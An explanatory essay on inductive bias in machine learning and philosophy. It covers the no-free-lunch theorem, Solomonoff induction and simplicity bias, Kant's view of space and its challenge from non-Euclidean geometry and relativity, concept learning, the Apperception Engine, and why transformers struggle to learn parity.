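# Inductive bias and whether learned models can represent unfamiliar worlds

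## What inductive bias is and why every learner needs it

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner, human or machine, prefer one generalisation over another when both fit everything it has seen. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the term its usual definition in 1980, which Gordon and desJardins quote in their 1995 survey of research on choosing biases. He defined it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", other than strict consistency with the examples. For instance, a visitor who walks past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3 expects number 4 next. But an odder numbering, in which 5 comes next, fits the three houses equally well, as Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). The visitor's confidence in 4 must therefore come from something other than the three numbers.

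A learner also needs an ontology, meaning the kinds of things, properties and relations it uses to describe the world. A family whose weather diary has columns only for temperature and rain would record a gale as a cool, wet day. However many years they kept the diary, nobody could find a pattern about wind in it.

An ontology can be the most severe kind of bias. Utgoff and Mitchell's 1982 paper *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* describes a program that has to learn when a certain method solves an integral. The method works for the fifth and seventh powers of the cosine but not for an even power. The program's language had terms for integers and real numbers but none for odd integers, so it could not form a description that fit the examples. Utgoff and Mitchell's remedy was to extend the language. By tracing a successful solution backwards, the program could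 work out that the exponent minus one, divided by two, has to be a whole number, and could add that condition as a new term.

A learner's assumptions could prevent it from finding the right description of an unfamiliar world, or only delay it. People have long asked which is true of human minds, and Immanuel Kant's view of space is the best-known case. For machines, we can answer part of the question by counting.

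### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose a learner must answer yes or no for every string of three bits. There are eight strings, from 000 to 111, and each can have either answer, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. A teacher labels six of the strings: yes for 100 and 101, no for 000, 001, 010 and 011. Each label halves the number of functions that still fit, so four remain. They differ only in their answers for 110 and 111.

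| Rule that fits all six labels | 110 | 111 | Correct answers if the learner guesses "yes, yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes if the first bit is 1 | yes | yes | 2 |
| Yes if the first bit is 1, unless the other two are both 1 | yes | no | 1 |
| Yes if the first bit is 1, unless the string ends in 10 | no | yes | 1 |
| Yes if the string starts with 10 | no | no | 0 |

The guess gets one of the two answers right on average, and so does every other guess. For example, "no, no" scores 0, 1, 1 and 2 down the same rows. Someone who feels sure that the top row is right is relying on an inductive bias, since the six labels support it no more than the other three.

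David Wolpert proved the general result in 1996. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) summarises it for yes/no problems. If all possible labellings are weighted equally, every learner is right on average on 50% of the cases it has not seen. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook version, which does not use an average, every learner has some task on which it very probably does badly while another learner does perfectly. Using trial runs to choose a learner does not help either. On average over all possible functions, a researcher who always picks the learner that did worst in the trials does as well as one who picks the best.

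It follows that nobody can justify a learning method absolutely. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues for a weaker, relative justification. Given a hypothesis class, meaning the set of all functions the learner could output, one can prove that a method does well relative to that class. The proof doesn't show whether the class suits the world. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses the theorem as the basis for measuring bias. Every learner must do better than chance on some functions and worse on others, and its inductive bias consists of the functions it tends to arrive at from little data. A researcher can therefore measure a model's bias by giving it many small datasets and looking at how it extrapolates.

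### Where a model's bias comes from

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training changes them in small steps, each of which lowers the error on some examples, usually through a procedure called stochastic gradient descent. Current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, mainly for machine translation, according to *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026). A transformer represents each token, which is a word or piece of a word, as a list of numbers. For each position in the text, an operation called attention then computes how relevant the other positions are and averages the information from them, weighted by relevance. In a language model, which predicts the next token, each position uses information only from the positions before it.

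The bias of such a model has three main sources: its architecture, its training procedure and the data on which it trained earlier.

A model's architecture affects its outputs even before training. Goldblum and colleagues used copies of GPT-2, an early language model, with random initial parameters to generate strings of ten binary symbols. The copies produced strings with a short repeating pattern exponentially more often than irregular ones.

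The training procedure matters because a large network can usually fit its data in many ways. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, review a simple case that Zhang and colleagues analysed in 2017. In linear regression with at least as many features as data points, many solutions can fit perfectly, and gradient descent ends at the one with the smallest weights, although no one programmed it to prefer small weights. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping weights small is in effect a strong prior for short programs. A prior is the probability that a learner gives each hypothesis before it sees the data.

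Zhang and colleagues also trained image classifiers on pictures with randomly assigned labels. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, yet the same networks classified new pictures well when trained on the real labels. The hypothesis class therefore excluded very little, and the useful bias must have been in how training selected among the many perfect fits. Textbooks distinguish restriction bias, which removes hypotheses, from preference bias, which only ranks them.

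Earlier data can shape a model's inductive bias through pretraining, a first long training on broad data. Fine-tuning, a short training on a specific task, then starts from the pretrained parameters. Vafa and colleagues compared a pretrained transformer with an untrained one on a toy world in which an object steps left and right among five positions. They fine-tuned both on small tasks whose answer depended only on the object's position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the pretrained model scored 0.48 for giving the same answer to sequences that end in the same position, against 0.27 for the untrained one. It did slightly worse at telling different positions apart, scoring 0.68 against 0.74, so pretraining had shifted the bias only partly towards the true structure.

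A pretrained model can also pick up a pattern from the prompt alone, with no change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) sets out an explanation that several groups have developed. Suppose the training sequences come from many different sources. The best possible predictor of this mixture behaves as if it assigned a probability to each source and revised these probabilities as a sequence unfolds. Fixed parameters can store this whole procedure, so the model can adapt to a prompt without changing them. In this explanation, the prior is how often each source occurred in training.

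To find out what a trained model represents, researchers often fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) that predicts some quantity, such as the position in the toy world. A successful probe shows that the information is easy to read from the activations, but not that the model relies on it. Vafa and colleagues object that many quantities may be readable from the same activations, and a probe doesn't show which of them the model uses.

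### Delay and prohibition

When a bias takes the form of a prior, one can calculate how much harm it does. Suppose a learner starts with odds of about a million to one (2²⁰ to 1) in favor of a rival over the true hypothesis. One bit is a factor of two, so the odds are 20 bits against the true hypothesis. Suppose also that each observation is typically 1.41 times as probable under the true hypothesis as under the rival. That factor is the square root of two, so each observation typically shifts the odds half a bit toward the true hypothesis. The odds are even after 40 observations, and after 60 they favor the true hypothesis by 10 bits, or about a thousand to one.

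The waiting time is the initial deficit divided by the gain per observation, so a large deficit or a small gain can make it long. If both hypotheses predict the same thing for all the data the learner sees, the gain is zero and the true hypothesis never catches up, even if its prior is only slightly lower. More of the same data will not help, because the learner needs observations on which the two hypotheses' predictions differ.

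No evidence can raise a prior of zero, because Bayes's rule multiplies the prior by a factor that depends on the evidence. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives an example in which the zero is easy to overlook. A bird-watcher who knows nothing about ravens treats every possible share of black ravens, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. Because the range is continuous, any exact share has probability zero, including 100%. After a million black ravens and no others, "all ravens are black" still has probability zero. If the bird-watcher instead gives that hypothesis half of the initial probability, seeing a hundred black ravens and no others raises it to about 99%.

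Yet even with the first prior, the bird-watcher predicts well. After a thousand black ravens, the calculation gives a probability of about 99% that the next ten will also be black. A learner can be nearly always right about what comes next and still be unable to learn the true general law, so predictive success is weak evidence that it has learned the law.

### Solomonoff's error bound

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that gives every computable world a prior probability above zero. A world here is any rule, possibly involving chance, that generates a sequence of symbols, and it is computable if a program can calculate its probabilities. The predictor takes a weighted average of the forecasts of all such worlds and updates the weights by Bayes's rule. A world μ starts with a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest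 program for it, so each extra bit halves the starting weight.

Solomonoff proved that the predictor's total error is finite in every such world. Take the squared difference between its probabilities and the true ones at each step, average over the histories that the true world produces, and add up the results over the whole infinite future. The total is at most the length of the shortest program for the true world, times 0.69:

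Σₜ E Σₐ ( μ(a | x₁…xₜ₋₁) − ξ(a | x₁…xₜ₋₁) )² ≤ K(μ) · ln 2

Here ξ is Solomonoff's predictor, a ranges over the possible next symbols, x₁…xₜ₋₁ is the history so far, and E is the average over histories. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this bound the key result that justifies the method for long sequences of low complexity. For a world with a 1,000-bit program, the total is at most 693 however long the sequence runs, so the errors must shrink towards zero. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* states that in a world without chance, the number of mistakes is of the order of the complexity.

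The average gives the true world's forecast some weight w, so it assigns any sequence at least w times the probability that the true world assigns it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, derives from this that the predictor's extra loss, in bits, never exceeds −log₂ w. If the true world has a prior of one in a million, the extra loss is at most about 20 bits in total, however long the sequence.

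The guarantee covers only computable worlds, and Sterkenburg remarks that it is hard to evaluate whether nature is one. Also, no program can carry out the prediction exactly, and Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument shows why. Given any computable predictor, one can build an endless sequence by repeatedly computing its forecast for the next bit and writing down whichever bit it gave a probability of a half or less. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never converges on it. K(μ) also depends on the choice of programming language. Program lengths in two languages agree up to a constant, but for a particular sequence that constant can be arbitrarily large.

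Sterkenburg adds that the predictor would converge under any prior that gives every computable world a probability above zero, whether or not that prior favors simpler worlds. The preference for simplicity determines how long the predictor takes to converge in each world.

Real networks only approximate such an ideal predictor, and the approximation matters most in unfamiliar worlds. Li and Teng suppose that a trained model's average loss exceeds the ideal by a small amount η. In a world with prior w, the ideal predictor's error is of the order of log(1/w). They prove a bound of the order of log(1/w) + η/w for the approximate predictor, and prove that no better bound holds in general. If w is 2⁻²⁰ and η is a thousandth of a bit, the first term is 20 and the second is about 1,049. The proof uses histories that hardly ever occur in training. A model can predict no better than a coin flip along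 such a history while barely raising its training loss, but in the rare world that history is certain to occur.

This is a worst case. Li and Teng show that such predictors exist, not that trained transformers are among them, and when they average over worlds weighted by training frequency, the extra error is only of order η. Still, a positive prior alone does not protect a trained network. An approximate learner may be nearly unable to learn a world that the ideal learner is only slow to learn. Li and Teng see this as a reason for fine-tuning and for synthetic data aimed at rare but important tasks. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) explores a broader remedy, pretraining on the output of random computations, which in theory gives some weight to every computable distribution.

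### Is one simplicity bias enough?

Goldblum and colleagues accept Wolpert's proof but reject its relevance to practice. The theorem gives equal weight to all possible datasets, and almost all of those are noise. At most about one bit string in 500,000 can be compressed by 20 or more bits. But when the group used trained networks to compress the labels of image datasets and a range of tabular datasets, most shrank far below the size that random labels would need. They argue that real problems share a low complexity, and that a single learner with a broad preference for simple functions can serve many of them.

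In their most striking test, they took tables from unrelated fields, such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each column into a pixel so that networks built for pictures could classify the rows. The pixels had no meaningful arrangement, so the networks' built-in assumptions about neighbouring pixels were useless. The networks still classified new rows well, and a theoretical limit on their error, calculated from how far the trained networks could be compressed, came close to the measured error. In another experiment, the group scored number sequences by the length of the shortest formula for them. The formula (2 + i) × i, for instance, gives 0, 3, 8, 15. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave exponentially less probability to sequences with longer formulas. From these results, the group advises keeping the hypothesis class wide and building in simplicity as a soft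 preference, with few hard constraints.

Later work has narrowed the claim somewhat. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 datasets and traced much of the simplicity bias to the activation function, the small fixed function that a network applies at each unit. The common choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The researchers used a program to search for a better function for each dataset. For sorting pictures into classes, the search improved results very little and, when it started from ReLU, ended near the functions already in use. The new functions were clearly better when the same networks had to output a digit's value as a number from the same pictures. On 16 tables, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, an older method, and the new functions closed the gap.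 The improvements came with more complex solutions. In a table, a small change in an input, such as moving to the next day of the week, can change the answer abruptly, and a bias towards smooth, simple functions makes such jumps hard to learn.

The two sets of results on tables are compatible because they use different baselines. Goldblum and colleagues showed that a vision network does far better than chance on tables, while Teney and colleagues compared the standard bias with the best alternative they could find. A simplicity bias can be good in nearly every domain and still be second best in a particular one.

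Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a deeper objection. Classical learning theory has theorems that connect the simplicity of a whole hypothesis class with good generalisation, but they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function. The compression-based error limits that Goldblum and colleagues use are tight only if functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the world. That assumption may well be true of the data that people collect, and the philosophers discuss possible reasons. Nature may be simple, the way people gather and sort data may make the data simple, or the assumption may hold in some fields and not others. None of this makes Wolpert's uniform average a good picture of real problems, but it does mean that success on familiar data doesn't guarantee success in a world built differently. "Simple" means short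 in some language, and a law that is short in the terms of the unfamiliar world may be very long in the learner's own.

### Expressible, learnable, usable

To say that a model "cannot represent" an unfamiliar world may mean several things, and it helps to put three questions to each case.

To learn the right description, a model must be able to express it, meaning that some setting of its parameters computes it. Utgoff and Mitchell's program failed because it lacked the term "odd integer". Modern networks are far more flexible, but they still have limits. Goldblum and colleagues point out that a transformer performs a bounded amount of computation on each input, which rules out many short algorithms.

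Is it learnable, meaning that training on a realistic amount of data finds such a setting? The delays calculated above are about learnability, and so is the example of parity, the rule that determines whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Parity is short to state, but transformers rarely learn it.

Vafa and colleagues designed a test of whether a model applies what it has represented to new tasks. They fine-tune the model on a new task and use its subsequent behavior to assess whether it has acquired a world model, an internal description of a domain's state and how that state changes. In several domains, they found models that predicted their training sequences very well but made little use of the underlying state when the task changed.

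## Kant, Euclidean space and the discovery that space is curved

The human mind is a learner too, and Immanuel Kant gave the best-known account of what it brings to experience. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he argued that our idea of space can't come from experience, because a person must already be able to represent space to see two lamps as being in different places. He added that we can think of a space with nothing in it but can't imagine there being no space. He concluded that space is the form in which our senses present things outside us, and that it doesn't belong to things as they are in themselves.

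Kant calls the representation of a particular thing an "intuition". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Views on Space and Time* (2009) illustrates the term with the example of flour. If flour makes a baker's nose itch, the itch is a sensation and represents nothing outside the baker. Seeing a pile next to the bowl is an intuition, because it presents something in a place. Recognising the pile as flour also requires a concept.

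Kant thought that some concepts also come before experience. He listed twelve of these "categories", including unity, plurality and cause. Perone illustrates this in *Generalisation, Kant's schematism and Borges' Funes el memorioso* with a red ball on a billiard table. We can learn "red" by seeing many red things, but we cannot learn "one" by seeing many single things, because we would already need the concept of "one" to pick them out.

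Kant took Euclid's geometry to be certain, and it was the only geometry that anyone had studied in depth. He argued that its theorems must hold, whereas from experience we could learn only that nobody has yet found a space with more than three dimensions. He also argued that the theorems are not true by definition, since thinking about the definition of a triangle will not show that its angles add up to 180°. A geometer has to construct a triangle, on paper or in the imagination, and add lines to it. He called such knowledge synthetic, because it goes beyond definitions, and a priori, because it doesn't rest on experience. His explanation was that geometry describes the form of our own intuition. Everything we perceive has to fit that form, so geometry is both certain and true of the objects around us.

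In effect, Kant gave every non-Euclidean geometry a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. He did so only for human beings, because he wrote that we cannot judge whether other thinking beings are bound by the same conditions.

### How physics came to need another geometry

Euclid's least obvious axiom states that exactly one parallel to a straight line passes through any point not on that line. Many mathematicians tried to prove it from the other axioms. In 1829 Nikolai Lobachevsky published a geometry in which many parallels to a line pass through the same point, and it turned out to be as consistent as Euclid's.

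Curvature explains how the geometries are related. Carl Friedrich Gauss measured the curvature of a surface at a point as K = 1/(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the greatest and least radii of curvature there. A plane has K = 0 and a sphere of radius R has K = 1/R². On a saddle the two curves bend in opposite ways, so K is negative. Where K is constant, a triangle with angles α, β and γ (in radians) and area A obeys

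α + β + γ − π = K · A

On a globe, a triangle from the North Pole to two points on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other, has three right angles, or 270° in all. On a saddle-shaped surface the sum is less than 180°. Inhabitants of a surface could find its curvature by measuring triangles, without seeing it from outside. In 1854 Bernhard Riemann extended the idea to spaces of three or more dimensions.

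The consistency of non-Euclidean geometry did not refute Kant. He could accept that denying Euclid's axioms involves no contradiction, because he held that the axioms go beyond definitions. He wrote that the concept of a figure enclosed by two straight lines contains no contradiction, and that such a figure is impossible only because we cannot construct it in space. (On a sphere, any two meridians enclose such a figure.) According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Philosophy of Mathematics*, recent commentators broadly reject the old view that non-Euclidean geometry made Kant's philosophy of mathematics obsolete.

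General relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915, was a more serious problem. It says that matter curves space and time, so Euclid's theorems are not exactly true of physical space. The theory predicted that starlight passing close to the Sun would bend by about 1.7 seconds of arc (a two-thousandth of a degree), about half of it due to the curvature of space. Astronomers observed the bending during an eclipse in 1919.

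The discovery took so long because a slightly curved space and a flat one give almost the same measurements at everyday scales. According to general relativity, the Earth's radius is about 1.5 millimetres longer than a Euclidean calculation from its surface area would give, so surveyors could have measured fields for thousands of years without finding evidence against Euclid. The long delay is therefore poor evidence that people cannot conceive of other geometries. The concepts came from pure mathematics rather than measurement. In *Non-Euclidean Geometry*, Einstein remarked that overcoming the old view took about a century and began there, long before physicists needed it.

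### Imagining life in a curved space

The physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz attacked Kant's view some forty years before general relativity. He asked whether we can imagine a curved world. In *The Origin and Meaning of Geometrical Axioms* (1876), he defined imagining strictly, as being able to picture the whole series of sense impressions one would have in such a world.

He began by imagining intelligent beings who live on a surface and perceive nothing outside it. They could reason as well as we do and still arrive at different axioms. On a sphere, they would find that any two "straightest" lines eventually cross and that large triangles have larger angle sums than small ones. They would have no notion of two figures with the same shape and different sizes. On an egg, they could not slide a triangle from one end to the other without changing its shape.

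For three dimensions, Helmholtz used a convex mirror, like the silvered globes in gardens. The reflection of a man walking away shrinks, but so does the reflection of his ruler, so the man in the mirror counts the same number of centimetres as the real one. He could not discover by measuring that his world is distorted. The mathematician Eugenio Beltrami had similarly represented a negatively curved space inside an ordinary ball, and Helmholtz used this representation to work out what a visitor from flat space would see there. The most distant objects would seem to be, say, a hundred feet away. As the visitor walked towards them, they would swell, and two lines that had looked parallel would spread apart. Convex spectacles have much the same effect, and Helmholtz expected the visitor to adapt about as easily as people adapt to those, which takes them only hours.

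If we can imagine such a world in detail, he argued, Euclid's axioms cannot follow from the form of our perception. But Helmholtz thought we cannot imagine a fourth dimension, because it would be entirely new to our senses. In his view, our bodily make-up limits how many dimensions we can picture, but does not restrict us to picturing flat space. Riemann's algebra handles any number of dimensions, so a person can still calculate in four without picturing them.

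Helmholtz also saw that a strict Kantian could defend Euclidean geometry against any measurement. Every measurement of length assumes that the ruler keeps its shape, and geometry alone cannot show that it does. A Kantian could therefore decide that any object whose measurements disagree with Euclid is not rigid, and no experiment could prove this wrong. But the axioms would then be definitions of "rigid", and Kant had insisted that they are more than definitions. Experience can test geometry only in combination with some mechanics.

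### Did Kant mean the space of perception?

Another defence is that Kant described space as we perceive it, and that physicists study something else. P. F. Strawson gave a well-known version in *The Bounds of Sense* (1966), where he suggested that Euclid's geometry is true of how things look.

Hans Reichenbach, in *The Theory of Relativity and A Priori Knowledge* (1920, translated in 1965), had already rejected the same defense of Kant in the case of time. Some philosophers had tried to reconcile Kant with relativity by separating the time we experience from the time of physics. Reichenbach replied that Kant meant his a priori principles to be presuppositions of science, not just features of our sensations. Kant's text supports this reading, since he claims that space is valid for everything that can appear to us as an outer object and uses this to explain why geometry applies to such objects.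 If Euclid's geometry describes only how things look, that explanation no longer works.

The narrower claim can also be tested. In 2017 William Warren and colleagues had people walk through a virtual hedge maze with two "wormholes" that turned them and moved them elsewhere without their noticing. No flat map fits such a maze, but the participants learned to find their way and were unaware of any inconsistency. When they had to take a shortcut, their headings were off by about 40° in the direction expected from the wormholes. This suggests that people can learn and use a layout that breaks Euclid's rules when they walk through it, though a single scene might still look Euclidean to them.

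### Principles that make measurement possible but can change

Kant's term "a priori" had meant both "true for all time" and "constituting the object of knowledge", and Reichenbach proposed keeping only the second meaning. A physicist cannot tell from instrument readings alone what is being measured. To speak of an electron's path, for example, a physicist must assume that it is the same electron from one moment to the next. Reichenbach called such assumptions principles of coordination, because they link mathematical symbols to things in the world. Euclid's geometry was one of these principles in earlier physics.

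Kant thought such principles last forever because, if every experience presupposes them, no experience can contradict them. Reichenbach answered that a physicist can perhaps always save a single principle, but not always a whole system of them. Suppose someone insists that a gas obeys pV² = constant, where p is its pressure and V its volume, although the readings fit pV = constant. They could blame the apparatus, drop the worst readings and draw a curve through the rest, but then different ways of calculating the same quantity would no longer give one definite value. Reichenbach held that relativity had exposed a conflict of this kind, in which physicists could not both keep all the principles that had seemed self-evident and go on drawing ordinary conclusions from their data.

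Reichenbach used the idea of successive approximation to explain how instruments that all rely on the old principles can still be used to find new ones. The old principles are nearly right in ordinary cases, so instruments that rely on them can be accurate enough to show that the principles fail elsewhere. An astronomer measuring how starlight bends near the Sun can treat the light inside the telescope as travelling in straight lines, because the error over that distance is negligible. Loránd Eötvös assumed Euclidean geometry within his torsion balance, and his results still supported a curved geometry for the space between the stars.

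This reply to Kant is the most informative about how a learner can escape its own bias. It requires the unfamiliar world to resemble the familiar one somewhere. Physicists could start from a small region where space is almost flat, but a learner would have no such starting point in a world that was unlike its old one everywhere.

De Boer, in *Kant, Reichenbach, and the Fate of A Priori Principles*, reads the young Reichenbach as wanting to transform Kant's philosophy, not oppose it. Friedman (1998), in *Logical positivism*, recounts that Reichenbach and Rudolf Carnap soon gave up the a priori and spoke of conventions, as Henri Poincaré had done. The difficulty behind this change was explaining how a principle that scientists can revise differs from a convention that they choose. *The Relative Necessity of the Kantian A Priori*, a recent talk on Reichenbach and Ernst Cassirer, addresses this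 question, according to its abstract.

Michael Friedman tried to answer that question in *Dynamics of Reason* (2001). He distinguished a theory's mathematics, the principles that give the mathematics physical meaning, and the empirical laws. Newton's law of gravitation is about accelerations, and his laws of motion specify what counts as an acceleration. Without the laws of motion, the law of gravitation would be neither true nor false. In Einstein's theory, Riemann's geometry supplies the mathematics. The principle of equivalence connects that geometry to experience, since it says that freely falling bodies follow the straightest paths in curved spacetime. The field equations are the empirical laws.

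Friedman was arguing against W. V. Quine, who held that we test all our beliefs against experience together and that they differ only in how reluctant we are to give them up. Friedman replied that beliefs also differ in role, since we may need to accept one before we can test another. A critic can object that physicists do test the equivalence principle, and very precisely. Friedman accepted that a principle may start as an empirical finding and later take on the constitutive role, becoming a presupposition. The difference therefore lies in a statement's function within a theory.

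### Can a learner acquire richer concepts?

Physicists came to have concepts that Kant lacked. Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that learning cannot explain how people get new concepts. He held that people learn a concept by forming a hypothesis about what it applies to and then testing it. Someone learning a word for things that are red and square must at some point consider the hypothesis that the word applies to whatever is red and square. Fodor concluded that anyone who can consider this hypothesis already has the concept and is learning only a label for it.

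The argument matters most for whole systems of concepts. A learner who can combine complete statements with "and", "or" and "not", but cannot say "all" or "some", has no way to state what "all" means for an unlimited number of things. The learner can therefore never form the right hypothesis about the word's meaning. Fodor allowed that a mind may grow richer in other ways, for instance by maturing, but he denied that this is learning.

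Susan Carey answered in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) that some learning is not hypothesis testing of this kind. Her main example is counting. Infants can track up to three or four individual objects and roughly tell large quantities apart, but neither ability lets them represent exactly seven. Between about two and four years old, children learn to recite "one, two, three, four" as little more than a rhyme. They then work out what "one" means, several months later "two", and then "three". At some point they notice that the next word in the rhyme goes with one more object, which gives meaning to the whole list. In this process, which Carey calls bootstrapping, the child first learns symbols by their order alone and fills in their meaning afterwards.

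The main question is whether the last step assumes what it is supposed to explain. In 2006 Lance Rips and colleagues pointed out that the child's evidence also fits a number system that starts again after some point, as hours do on a clock. As in the house-number problem, something in the child must favor the endless version. In 2012 Steven Piantadosi and colleagues wrote a program that goes through similar stages and ends with a general rule for counting. It starts with tests for sets of one, two and three, some operations on sets, the order of the number words, and the ability to use a rule within itself. Fodor could say that these ingredients already contain the concept of number, while Carey could reply that the concept didn't exist until the program combined them.

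Both are right, but Fodor's argument concerns only what a learner can express. Utgoff and Mitchell's program gained the term "odd integer" only because its operations could already define it. Although a neural network doesn't formulate hypotheses in words, its architecture fixes which functions it can compute, and training can't add to them. But if a learner's starting language is rich enough to describe any computation, Fodor's limit excludes very few worlds. What the learner can find in practice then depends on how long the right description is in its current terms, and a new concept helps by shortening that description. Riemann defined curvature with the calculus of his day, and Einstein then used that concept to state a law he could hardly have found otherwise.

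### Could a description be wholly alien to us?

Donald Davidson questioned whether it makes sense to speak of a completely different way of describing the world. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), he equated having a conceptual scheme with having a language, so a wholly different scheme would be a language we could not translate. He argued that we cannot make sense of a language whose sentences are mostly true but untranslatable, because we have no grasp of what makes a sentence true in another language apart from translating it into one we know. If none of a creature's behavior can be translated, we also have no reason to call that behavior speech.

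For partial differences he used a sailing example. A friend watches a ketch, a two-masted boat, go by and calls it a handsome yawl, which is a similar boat with its rear mast further back. The friend may have misjudged where the mast is, or may use "yawl" for what we call a ketch. We can decide between these only by assuming that the friend is right about most other things. So we can make sense of a disagreement only when we agree about a great deal, and there is no sharp line between having different concepts and having different beliefs.

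Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that whether something exists should not depend on whether we can understand it. If people's minds never developed beyond the age of nine, they could use Davidson's argument to conclude, wrongly, that there is nothing they could not come to understand. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, argued that a historian can learn to use an old scientific vocabulary like a native speaker without being able to translate it into modern terms, so we may understand a vocabulary we cannot translate.

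Nagel's objection seems decisive against using Davidson's argument to show that every learner can represent every world. The argument concerns what an interpreter could recognise as a description. It is more useful for showing that a researcher can identify a learner's unfamiliar concepts only through the many predictions and judgments that the researcher and learner share. When they share few of these, it may be impossible to tell an unfamiliar concept from a mistake.

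### The Apperception Engine

Richard Evans turned Kant's theory into a program called the Apperception Engine, described in *Kant's Cognitive Architecture* (Evans, 2020). ("Apperception" here means bringing sensory information together into a coherent whole.) The engine takes a short sequence of sensor readings and looks for a theory that explains it. If a light reads on, off, on, off, a suitable theory is that the light starts on, that on causes off at the next moment and off causes on, and that the light is never both on and off. With such a theory, the engine can predict later readings, work out earlier ones and fill in missing ones.

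Many theories can explain the same readings. In *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (2020), Evans argues that explaining the sequence is therefore not enough to make sense of it. The engine also requires a theory to meet four conditions modelled on Kant:

- Relations must connect all the objects, directly or through other objects.
- Every concept must be tied to others by a rule about which of them exclude each other.
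- The state of the world must obey these rules at every moment.
- Causal rules must link each moment to the next.

Evans tested the program on five kinds of task. One kind used rows of cells, each switching on or off by a fixed rule that depended on its neighbours. The program received only the readings and had to work out which cells were next to each other. The other tasks used drum rhythms and nursery tunes, number and letter sequences from intelligence tests, scenes in which objects disappear behind others, and worlds that the program observed through both light and touch sensors. The program did much better than the neural networks Evans chose for comparison, and about as well as people on the intelligence-test sequences. When he switched off any one of the four conditions, performance fell noticeably.

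*Making sense of sensory input* (2019) attributes the engine's success with so little data to its strong inductive bias, which comes from the Kantian conditions and the language in which the engine writes theories. The test of switching off conditions supports this, but only for small worlds with fixed causal rules. The comparison with neural networks is now mainly of historical interest, because those networks learned only from the same small amount of data, while current models draw on long pretraining.

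The original engine needed its input as ready-made symbols. In a separate 2021 paper, Evans and colleagues added a small neural network that turns pixels into symbols. The combined system learned the rules of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from images.

The four conditions keep Kant's requirement that experience form a connected, causal whole, but omit his claim that space is Euclidean, which physics overturned. However, the engine's causal rules are deterministic, and Evans left chance for future work, so a world whose laws involve chance was outside the program's hypothesis class. A version that tolerates noise could still run on data from such a world, but it could treat a random event only as a reading that its theory failed to explain.

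## Parity, a short rule that transformers rarely learn

Researchers often use parity to study the gap between what a model can express and what it can learn. A string of bits has odd parity if it contains an odd number of ones, and even parity otherwise. The string 1011 has three ones, so its parity is odd. A child who can tell odd from even can apply this rule to a string of any length, but a transformer that has to answer in one pass, without writing out intermediate steps, usually fails to learn it when the strings are long.

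### Every bit matters

The sensitivity of a rule at a string is the number of single-bit changes that would change the answer. For parity, changing any one of the four bits in 1011 leaves two or four ones, so the answer changes from "odd" to "even" every time and the sensitivity is 4. Changing any single bit of any string changes its parity, so the sensitivity of parity is n at every string of length n.

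Most familiar rules are far less sensitive. The majority rule checks whether more than half of the bits are ones, so flipping one bit can change the answer only when the count is close to half. If 70 of 100 bits are ones, no single flip changes the answer, and the sensitivity for that string is zero. Averaged over all 100-bit strings, majority has a sensitivity of about 8, compared with 100 for parity. A rule that outputs the first bit has a sensitivity of 1.

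High sensitivity also means that a nearly correct rule can do no better than guessing. A network that counts the ones among the first 99 bits of a random 100-bit string and ignores the last bit gives the right parity exactly half the time. Gradient descent therefore has almost no signal to follow. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes parity over some subset of the bits as a long-standing hard case for gradient-based learning, and traces this finding to work by Kearns in 1998. In the worst case, a method that learns only from statistical averages over examples needs exponentially many examples.

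This difficulty affects every kind of neural network, but not a program that assumes from the start that the rule is some parity. Such a program can find the relevant bits by solving linear equations, and it needs only slightly more examples than there are bits, provided the labels are correct.

### A transformer that computes parity

Transformers have a further difficulty of their own: when attention averages over n positions, each bit counts for only about 1/n. Even so, Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, wrote down parameters with which a two-layer transformer computes parity. On 1011 it works like this:

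1. Attention in the first layer weights all positions equally. The result is the share of ones, which the network can compare with each position's place in the string.
2. A small network at each position checks whether the position's number equals the number of ones. Here it marks position 3.
3. In the second layer, one attention operation gives more weight to odd positions and another to even positions. The difference between them shows that the mark is at an odd position, so the parity is odd.

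This transformer was perfectly accurate on strings of up to 1,000 bits, but it gave the right answer a probability only slightly above one half. For a string of 99 bits, the formula for its output puts that probability at 0.50005 at most. When Chiang and Cholak tried to train transformers on parity, none learned it.

Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that two layers are the minimum for computing parity. Parity's average sensitivity grows in proportion to the length of the string, but that of any function a one-layer transformer computes grows only slightly faster than the square root of the length. They also designed a four-layer transformer that computes parity and avoids unrealistic features of earlier constructions, such as position signals that depend on the total length of the string. They count the most probable answer as the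 transformer's answer, however small its lead.

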